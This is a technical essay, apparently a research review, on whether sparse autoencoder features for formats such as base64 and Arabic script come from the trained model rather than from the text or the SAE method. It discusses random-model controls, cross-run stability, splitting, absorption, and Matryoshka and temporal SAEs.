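| Randomised except embeddings | As above, but the input and output embeddings stayed as trained |
| Untrained | The model had its original weights from before training |
| Noise control | The trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred |

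The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature and then judged whether highlighted tokens in other examples had activated it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens, ten times as many as in the main experiments, gave similar results in the two models tested.

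Heap and colleagues say that automated scores separated trained from random models in the earlier one-layer study. But that study's appendix reports the higher median for the shuffled model, so the two studies agree more than this description suggests.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, and that random weights preserve this sparsity. Suppose the input to a layer is $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists the few things present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

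$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active, so an SAE may still be able to find them. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear layers seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in random transformers.

A simple measure did show a difference between trained and randomised models. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its strongest activations were spread over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of trained models, but in randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't increase with depth. For example, one feature in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis, medical simulators and shoes. In the randomised models, features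 that responded to more tokens usually had less accurate descriptions. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

The two studies suggest that, when judging a format feature, the variety of text it fires on matters more than a good description. A feature that fires on ICAgICAg or the byte D8 wherever it occurs could come from the text alone. The main base64 feature fires on a wide variety of fragments and still has a clear interpretation, a combination neither study found in a random model. The feature for digits in base64 responds to few tokens, but distinguishing those digits from others requires context.

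This is moderate evidence that training matters, but it doesn't rule out a base64 feature in a random model. The SAEs for the largest Pythia model have about 260,000 features each, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss a handful of features for a rare format.

### The same formats in a second model

Bricken and colleagues also looked for their features in transformer B, the copy they had trained from a different random start. For each feature in A/1, they searched the matching dictionary, B/1, for the feature with the most similar activations over about 41 million tokens.

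| Context | Feature in A/1 | Best match in B/1 | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| DNA | A/1/2937 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |

The median correlation between a feature in A/1 and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons in the two transformers. The four format features therefore match their counterparts more closely than a typical feature does, and much more closely than a typical neuron does. Model B's Arabic feature is slightly cleaner than the original, because its weak activations are more specific to Arabic.

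Features without a good match may reflect real differences between the models, or the two SAEs may have split the same features differently. Splitting could also explain why base64 has the lowest correlation of the four. If the base64 features in B/1 divide base64 text slightly differently from those in A/1, the best match for A/1/2357 would cover slightly different tokens. Nobody seems to have tested this.

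The two SAEs had different random starts and learned from activations on different tokens, so chance in one run is unlikely to explain correlations this high. The text could still explain them, because both models learned from the Pile. Two shuffled models could each have a feature for "span", and those features would fire on almost exactly the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues call agreement between two such similar models the most minimal kind of universality.

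The SoLU models of 2022, which had a different activation function and somewhat different training data, had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals. The smallest dictionary for transformer A has a feature for each of these. Bricken and colleagues also found a base64 feature so consistently that they used its presence to check whether an SAE run had worked. This evidence is informal, but it covers many more runs than the comparison of A/1 with B/1.

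### Why the logit weights agree less

The two Arabic features have nearly the same activations, but the correlation between their logit weights is only 0.23. This correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally, and most tokens have nothing to do with Arabic, so it can be low even if the features have similar effects on Arabic tokens.

Suppose 1% of the vocabulary is Arabic, and both features raise the weights of these tokens by 5.5 standard deviations. All other differences are random and unrelated between the models. If $p$ is the Arabic share of the vocabulary and $m$ is the increase, the correlation is

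$$\frac{p(1-p)m^2}{1+p(1-p)m^2}=\frac{0.30}{1.30}\approx 0.23$$

In this invented example, the features promote exactly the same tokens, but the correlation is as low as the real one. The real weights have a similar pattern, with Arabic tokens in a separate group that has high weights in both models and the other tokens in a large cloud with little correlation. Bricken and colleagues think the cloud is there because interference from other features keeps the model from setting these weights to zero.

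An even more extreme case is a pair of features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, which is the only token with a high weight in both models. Their weights for other tokens may hardly matter, because those tokens are already very unlikely after "pone".

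A better comparison uses only the tokens that actually come next. For each position $t$, Bricken and colleagues multiplied the feature's activation by its logit weight for the following token:

$$a_i(t)=f_i(t)\,v_{i,\,\mathrm{next}(t)}$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $v_{i,\,\mathrm{next}(t)}$ is its logit weight for the token that follows. The score is high where a feature fires and promotes the correct token. The researchers computed it at many positions for features in both models and found that features with similar activations usually also had similar scores. The low correlation of the raw weights is therefore weak evidence against the Arabic match.

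### A second SAE on the same model

Agreement is often much worse when researchers compare individual features in large dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order for each SAE and varied only the random starting weights.

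To compare two SAEs, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in the other and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the trend suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many they added.

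A feature with no match in the other SAE can still be meaningful. One unmatched feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. This feature may represent a real pattern that the other SAE didn't include or divided differently.

These results probably overstate how unstable A/1 is. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries and SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs, and A/1 has a small dictionary and an L1 penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how the type of SAE affects stability, using GPT-2. For most settings they compared many SAEs that differed only in their random starts, with 96 in the main experiment. They called a feature stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if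 one appeared in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The L1 version was much more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK version, but the share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

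Unstable features in different runs may still cover the same part of activation space. Suppose one SAE learns three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns these three:

```
(2/3,  2/3, 1/3)
(-2/3, 1/3, 2/3)
(1/3, -2/3, 2/3)
```

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where directions calculated from the unstable features of one run accounted well for the unstable features of other runs, although the individual features rarely recurred.

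For base64, comparisons across runs should therefore cover the whole group of features as well as each feature by itself. Comparing only single features could also hide a difference, because base64 features have similar decoder directions, and the letter feature in one run might count as a match for the digit feature in another. Comparing where the two features fire would reveal the mistake.

When Gerasimov and colleagues retrained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, a much smaller share of features recurred across runs than with the trained model, even though automated scores for the feature descriptions could still be high. A feature that recurs is therefore less likely to be one of the easily described features that random models produce. Recurrence is useful evidence that the text is not the feature's only source, although a feature for a very common token could recur even in a random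 model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give another reason not to rely on automated scores. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but fixed the encoder or decoder vectors at random values, or let the decoder vectors move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, so a clear description is weak evidence that training found the right direction for a feature.

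### Whether common formats recur more often

Neither study of repeated SAE runs reports results for base64, DNA or scripts, so we have to infer how stable those features are from how often they fire and what they respond to. In the GPT-2 study, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the features that fired most often had matches in every other run, while the rarest had none. Between these extremes the relationship was less regular, and many unmatched features fired more often than features with matches in every run.

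Korznikov and colleagues found that frequency strongly affected which features SAEs recovered from artificial data, where the true features were known. They created activations from 3,200 features, some more than ten thousand times as common as others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

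A feature as common as Arabic script in the Pile (0.13% of tokens) would rank in roughly the top 39% of these artificial features. It would be near the limit for TopK and well below the limits for the other three. These limits don't apply directly to language models, whose features are not random directions that fire independently. The L1 SAE in the one-layer study found an Arabic feature, for instance. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rare features.

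Stability also varies with the kind of pattern a feature detects. Among the well-described features in GPT-2, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features but only 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. Typical unstable features fired on "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. A base64 feature also responds to the form of the text, but it is less like these features because it covers a long stretch and many different tokens.

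Features for common formats therefore probably recur more often than features for rare concepts, and broad format features more often than the narrower features they split into. Recurrence would also depend on the training data. A base64 feature that appears in every SAE trained on the Pile might be missing from SAEs trained on ordinary web pages, if those pages contain much less base64.

### Removing a subspace and training again

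Another test is to remove a feature's direction from the activations and see whether a new SAE learns a similar feature anyway. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) used this test to check whether SAE training causes dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens.

Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense features, meaning all directions that combinations of them can produce. They removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense features and trained a third SAE. They repeated the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

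At both sizes, removing the dense subspace left far fewer dense features than in the original SAE or the control. If SAE training produced dense features regardless of what the activations contained, new ones should have formed in the remaining directions. The result suggests that something in the dense subspace causes dense features. It doesn't show that the model learned this structure, because Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the test on a random model. They found separate evidence that the model uses some of the structure, including a pair of dense features that affects how uncertain its predictions are.

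The individual features may still not be the right units. Dense features often came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE used two features to represent one line. Sun and colleagues also warn that the features may span the correct subspace but not align with the model's own directions, and that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. They could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

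The same test could be run on base64:

1. Train an SAE and find all its base64 features, using both their activations and their nearest neighbours in direction.
2. Calculate a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the decoder directions of these features, and remove the subspace from every activation vector: $\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-QQ^\top\mathbf{x}$.
3. Train new SAEs on the changed activations with the same settings and several random starts.
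4. Repeat this after removing an equal number of other features that have similar densities and directions that are equally close together.
5. Compare how well the best feature in each new SAE, and the best group of features, identifies base64.

In the one-layer model, the three base64 features in A/1 span at most 3 of the 512 dimensions, so removing their directions would leave most of each activation vector intact. If the base64 features then disappeared but survived in the control, those directions would contain the information the SAE needs to form them. Running the same steps on a shuffled model would help show whether training put that information there.

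New base64 features in other directions would be harder to interpret. They could be a side effect of SAE training, or the first SAE may have captured only part of the base64 information. Fragments such as zf and Gp might still be identifiable from the remaining activations, and a new SAE could use whatever those fragments have in common. The researcher could remove the new features too and repeat the process. If base64 features disappeared after a few rounds, this would suggest that the base64 information occupies a limited subspace that the first SAE only partly covered.

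### Ultra-rare features

The one-layer SAEs of 2023 also produced features that do look like a side effect of training. In many of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a separate cluster of features that fired extremely rarely, on about one token in ten million in one example, and they judged this cluster to be an artifact. Almost none of its features had a clear meaning, while nearly all those in the more frequent cluster did. With longer training, more of the rare features stopped firing altogether.

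Neel Nanda reported a similar cluster in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. About 60% of the 16,384 features in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction, but their decoder directions varied widely. On one input, 95% of them fired together. They contributed little, since the reconstruction preserved 92% of the MLP's benefit with them and 91% without them.

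A second SAE with a different random start had a similar cluster, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda first took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the model. But when Nanda trained another SAE whose weights had to be perpendicular to that direction, a new cluster formed in a different direction. This is what one would expect if the clusters were a side effect of training, and it is the opposite of what Sun and colleagues later found for dense features.

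A reader's comment on Nanda's post offered an explanation. The L1 penalty pushes a useless feature to fire as rarely as possible, and the best encoder direction for this keeps the feature off for nearly all activation vectors. Many useless features could therefore end up with the same direction, both within one SAE and across SAEs trained on the same model. If that direction is unavailable, another may work almost as well. The features disappear slowly because their weights update only when they fire.

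Nanda found this explanation persuasive, but it predicts that the features should keep getting rarer, and in Nanda's run they started to fire more often after about 1.6 billion tokens. Nanda was also resetting the rarest features during training and later found an error in how the code handled the length of the decoder vectors. Either may have affected the result.

The ultra-rare features show that agreement between SAE runs alone can't rule out an artifact. A new random start changes the chance effects of training, but the penalty and the activations stay the same, so any side effect they cause can recur. The high correlations for base64 and Arabic are more convincing because those features also have a clear meaning and affect the model's predictions in a way that fits that meaning.

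## Deciding whether the finer features are separate units

The controls above can show that a base64 feature comes from the model, but not that its narrower versions are units the model uses. A model could represent base64 and digits without having a separate representation for digits in base64. An SAE trained on that model might still learn a feature for the combination, because a combined feature lowers the sparsity penalty.

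### Why the sparsity penalty favours combined features

Suppose the model represents base64 with one direction in activation space and digits with another at right angles to it, each with strength 1. A digit in a base64 string then has the activation vector (1, 1). If the SAE uses a separate feature for each direction, both features activate at 1 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. If it uses a combined feature with direction (0.71, 0.71), only that feature activates, at √2, and the penalty is 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the vector exactly, so the combined feature gives the lower loss.

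| Token | Activation vector | Sum of activations with separate features | Sum after adding a combined feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in base64 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Digit in base64 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Digit elsewhere | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Once the combined feature exists, the base64 feature fires only on letters. A/1/2357 behaves this way, so its failure to fire on digits is not evidence that the model treats letters and digits separately. Training a TopK SAE also favors the combined feature, because it uses one of the limited active slots instead of two.

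A combined feature also takes up a place in the dictionary, so splitting depends on dictionary size. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the dictionary lacks an unrelated feature of strength 1. Adding that feature would replace an error of 1 with a penalty of 0.1, a gain of 0.9 on each token where it occurs. The combined feature gains only 0.059 on each base64 digit, so it's the better choice only if base64 digits are at least 15 times as common. As the dictionary grows, the features it still lacks become rarer, and less common combinations become worth adding. The number of base64 features could therefore rise from one to three to many more even if the model has no joint units.

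### Three explanations for a split

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE would find if its dictionary were unlimited. Many of these "true features" would form clusters with similar effects, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with fewer, less specific features. If so, choosing a dictionary size is like choosing a resolution, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large one.

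The arithmetic above fits a different explanation, in which the model uses a *compositional code*. It represents the context and the token separately, and the SAE merges them into a *local code*, with one feature for each combination. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one can use nine features, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Bricken and colleagues also considered this possibility, and noted that if it is correct, a better training method might recover the separate parts from the same model.

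There may also be no definite number of features to find. A model might represent some property as a continuous range of directions, known as a feature manifold, which an SAE can divide into any number of pieces. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this could be why splitting continued in their larger dictionaries. The explanation may differ from feature to feature, including among the three base64 features in A/1.

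### When two sets of logits don't add up

Bricken and colleagues expected the local code to be at least partly real, because a model can't always make sharp predictions by adding separate ones. In their example, if the model represented "the" and physics independently, its logits for the word after "the" in a physics text would be the sum of a boost for words that follow "the" and a boost for words common in physics.

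Adding logits multiplies odds. Suppose "the" makes the word "Lagrangian" 3 times as likely as usual, and a physics context makes it 10 times as likely. Together they make it about 30 times as likely. If the true figure for "the" in physics is 300, this prediction is too low by a factor of ten. Increasing either feature's weight would make its predictions worse where it occurs alone. A joint feature avoids this by adding the missing ln 10, or about 2.3, to the logit only when both conditions hold.

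A joint feature for two clues is useful only if the clues interact. If they are independent given the next token, adding their logits gives the right prediction. For digits in base64, the interaction may be weak. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits in all text, so a digit rarely follows a single-digit token. A general digit feature could therefore lower the logits of digits in every context, and its effect would add correctly to that of a general base64 feature. The one-layer model could learn this rule without its MLP, since the rule depends only on the current token.

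A joint feature matters more for predicting other tokens. A percent sign or a full stop often follows a digit in ordinary text but never in base64. A general digit feature that raised the logits of these tokens would make predictions worse in base64 unless the base64 feature lowered them by more.

A researcher could measure the interaction from average activation vectors for four kinds of token:

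$$\Delta=\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{base64 digit}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{base64 letter}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{other digit}}+\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{other letter}}$$

In the two-direction example, Δ = (1, 1) − (1, 0) − (0, 1) + (0, 0) = 0. If the model had a separate direction for digits in base64, that direction would remain in Δ. ReLU neurons would rarely give exactly zero, so the researcher would also have to check whether Δ changes the logits in a way that improves the predictions.

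Some evidence for local codes comes from individual neurons, without an SAE. Elhage and colleagues informally observed neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, each of which combines a token with a context. If those observations are right, some joint units exist in the models themselves.

### Gaps in the broad feature

In *feature absorption*, a failure related to splitting, the broad feature remains but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

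They first demonstrated absorption with artificial data made from four features at right angles. One occurred in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then made one of the rare features occur only with the common one. The SAE's version of the common feature stopped firing when that rare feature was present, and its direction for the rare feature became the sum of the two original directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. The same incentive applies to a feature for digits in base64, because it occurs only when the general base64 feature does.

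Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe to read the first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and compared it with public SAEs. In one SAE, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's as feature 6510's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

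Removing feature 1085, the feature for "short", damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers subtracted the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, removing the feature had no significant effect. The feature had therefore carried the information about the letter.

Their absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if none of the main letter features fires and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where a main feature fires weakly or several features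 share the absorbed information. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has moved the letter information to another token by then.

Chanin and colleagues use a separate test for splitting. They gave a classifier one SAE feature, then two, and so on, and counted a split whenever the extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, this test found one feature for lowercase and another for uppercase. They consider such splits less troubling than absorption because both features are easy to find.

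The first-letter task is still a standard test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains SAEs to learn hierarchies of features, uses it to measure both splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) treats the two as degrees of one problem. Its number α measures how far a second feature has taken over the meaning of the first, and is 0 in the ideal case and 1 for both splitting and full absorption.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split in a way that is easier to apply to base64. In a split, the narrower features together cover the broad feature's inputs and hardly overlap. The letter and digit features could meet this definition by themselves. The feature for encoded ASCII text fits less well because such text contains both letters and digits, so the feature may fire on many of the same tokens as the other two.

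Among the format features, the Arabic one looks most like absorption. A/1/3450 is a broad feature, but it does not fire on one frequent token, the prefix "al-", where A/1/3134 fires. This gap is much like the one at "short". To confirm absorption, a researcher would have to show that A/1/3134 also carries the general Arabic direction and that the model uses it there.

### Moving features between dictionaries

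Leask and colleagues tested what a larger dictionary adds by inserting its features into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A feature is "novel" if inserting it lowers the reconstruction error, because the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

They used SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they first sorted features by how similar their directions were to any direction in the smaller dictionary. An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, shows how well this works when features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 go into one of 768:

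| Highest cosine similarity | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Features with new directions nearly always lowered the error. One such feature, which fires on "make sure", had a similarity of only 0.35 to its nearest match in the smaller dictionary. But almost a third of the features that looked redundant also lowered the error, so direction alone does not reliably classify a single base64 feature. The right similarity threshold also varies between models, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma.

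Inserting a feature without removing the one it refines can also hide what a split adds. Suppose a small dictionary has a base64 feature with direction (1, 0) but no feature for digits. It reconstructs the vector (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. Inserting a combined base64-and-digit feature that contributes (1, 1) changes the reconstruction to (2, 1), and the squared error is still 1. If the combined feature replaces the base64 feature on that token, the error falls to zero.

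Leask and colleagues therefore also swapped whole groups of related features. On average, the swaps lowered the error and left fewer features active per token. For base64, the equivalent test is to replace A/0/45 with all three features from A/1. An improvement would show that the three describe the activations better than A/0/45 does, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses them as units.

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggested that these features were combinations. To break them into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the feature directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and was applied to the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each direction with about four parts on average. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts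 for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

The parts were usually meaningful. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features from ordinary SAEs of a similar size. When the researchers replaced the parts with the nearest directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

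These results count against the idea that a larger dictionary always gets closer to a list of basic units. They are weaker evidence that the model itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part may include something specific to each feature. Features for full stops in different contexts might also have similar directions only because they all predict a space and a capital letter, so a meta-SAE could find a shared part even if the model represented each context as a unit.

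### Making the broad feature survive

Another approach is to change the training so that a broad feature has to work without help from narrower ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by nesting smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2$$

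where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of nested sizes. A TopK-style rule keeps the features sparse in their experiments on Gemma.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for a base64 feature but not for a digit feature. On the vector (1, 1), the squared error is 2 if the base64 feature is inactive and 1 if it fires, so it should fire on digits too. Its activation is the same at every nested size, so it can't switch off when a digit feature becomes available. The digit feature then only has to add the remaining (0, 1), and the two features stay separate.

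Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on artificial data in which narrower features occurred only with their broader "parents". In the ordinary SAE, the parent feature stopped firing when one of its children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent kept firing, and the learned directions closely matched the true ones. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features, and their feature directions were less similar to one another, but they reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately.

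The method can't show on its own whether the model has a general base64 feature, because the loss rewards the SAE for learning broad features wherever they help. The method may also separate a combination that the model treats as one unit. Sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues showed that it doesn't remove every effect of dictionary size.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the opposite mistake is also possible. An ordinary SAE may split a punctuation feature into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, although the model's behaviour depends on the broader category. The paper notes that only the reconstruction term of an SAE's loss is tied directly to the model. The sparsity term can select between equally accurate descriptions, but it doesn't measure which of them the model uses.

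### Features without natural boundaries

If the model represents something as a continuous range, the SAE determines where one feature ends and the next begins. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. The SAEs covered the circle with features that each fired on a short arc, and larger SAEs used more and shorter arcs. The loss could keep falling until dozens of features covered the circle.

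The reason is the same arithmetic that favours a combined feature for base64 digits. With four evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two neighbouring ones needs activations that add up to 1.41. With eight directions the worst case is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Each extra direction reduces the total by less, but there is no particular number of features at which the reductions stop.

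This could prevent an SAE from finding rare features. In the model that Michaud and colleagues analysed, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold covered by $n$ features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If β is smaller than α, an SAE uses an increasing share of its features on common manifolds as it grows. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million different features.

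Real SAEs may avoid this problem. When points on the artificial manifolds also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs didn't divide the manifolds into ever smaller pieces, and the loss soon levelled off. Michaud and colleagues don't know the values of α and β for real models, and their analysis assumes that different features lie at right angles and that no absorption occurs.

The days of the week show why a continuous family of features can be hard to recognise. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post suggested checking whether narrow features fire together, since alternatives should rarely do so, while features that span a shared space should often do so. In the same comments, Bussmann and Leask reported that a single weekday feature in their smallest GPT-2 dictionary split into individual days in the one with 49,152 features, which also had features for several days at once.

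The letter and digit features would qualify as alternatives, because a base64 token usually contains either letters or digits. How much a string looks like encoded text could vary continuously, in which case the boundary of A/1/1544 might be arbitrary. The growing number of base64 features doesn't settle whether the variation is continuous. There are 4,096 possible two-character base64 fragments, so an SAE could keep adding features for combinations of context and token for a long time. It would be better evidence of a continuous family if larger dictionaries kept adding features while the directions of neighbouring features became nearly identical.

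### Using persistence to separate context from token

A base64 string usually spans many tokens, whereas the current token changes at every step. Ordinary SAEs ignore this difference because they treat each activation vector independently. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference to separate information that persists across tokens from information specific to the current token.

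They reserved 20% of the features for information that persists across tokens and left the other 80% for the rest. The first group was trained to reconstruct the activations by itself, as in a Matryoshka SAE. An additional loss term rewarded this group for having similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different activations on tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could have satisfied the term by making the features constant. For a base64 string, the context feature would probably be in the first group and the difference between digits and letters in the second.

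Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 features on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They measured how sharply features changed between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations. In Gemma, the persistent group scored 0.10 and the rest scored 0.15. The broad features of a Matryoshka SAE also scored 0.15, so nesting alone didn't make them steady. The new SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the other SAEs. Simple classifiers were also more accurate with the new features, both at identifying a text's topic and at identifying which passage a token came from.

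The choice of comparison token affected what the features captured. In Pythia, comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy at identifying the passage by 11 percentage points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10. A researcher interested in formats might prefer the random token. Some persistent features also kept firing after the text changed to an unrelated subject. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain the earlier context. This persistence could make the end of a base64 string harder to locate.

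As with Matryoshka SAEs, the training assumes the kind of separation it is meant to find. The evidence for a compositional code would be stronger if the two groups reconstructed base64 digits as accurately as an ordinary SAE with the same number of active features. A persistent error on those digits would suggest that the model adds something specific to the combination.

### Applying the tests to base64

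None of these studies reports a separate result for base64, DNA or scripts. Leask and colleagues mention the three base64 features from earlier work only as an example of splitting. Their own experiments covered whole dictionaries, which may include format features.

| Test | What researchers ran it on | How it could apply to base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | First letters of words | Find base64 tokens on which a probe succeeds but A/1/2357 is silent |
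| Stitching | Whole dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B | Replace A/0/45 with the three features from A/1 |
| Meta-SAE | All the directions in one GPT-2 dictionary | See whether the digit feature shares parts with base64 letters and with other digits |
| Matryoshka SAE | Artificial data, children's stories and Gemma 2 2B | See whether one base64 feature keeps firing on letters and digits |
| Manifold analysis | Mainly artificial shapes and simulations | See whether the features keep multiplying and their directions converge |
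| Temporal SAE | Exam questions, Wikipedia and web text | See whether base64 and digits fall into different groups |

Of the three base64 features, the digit feature, A/1/2364, has the strongest case for being a separate unit, because its low logit weights for digits are a distinct and correct prediction. But the prediction is correct because of the tokenizer, and it would also hold for random strings and for most digits outside base64.

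An SAE would also produce the distinct prediction if it merged two separate directions. Logit weights depend linearly on direction, apart from normalisation, so a merged feature with an activation of √2 adds the same logits as a base64 feature and a digit feature, each with an activation of 1. Examining the predictions after base64 digits can't distinguish the two descriptions, because the activation vector is the same in both.

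Checking whether the digit part is the same in other contexts could distinguish them. If it is, removing it from ordinary text should also make the model worse at ruling out a second digit. The published comparison of logit weights is slight evidence against a fully general digit direction, because such a direction might also have raised the logits of percent signs and other common continuations of numbers.

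A researcher could isolate the digit part with the method that Chanin and colleagues applied to "short", subtracting the letter feature's direction from the digit feature's and removing only the remainder from the activations. If digits then became more likely after a single digit, the remainder would encode the tokenizer's rule. Liu and Deng used a suitable control when they tested features that seemed to predict particular tokens. They compared each one with another feature that fired at the same position and had a direction of the same length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the first feature changed the predicted token's logit more.

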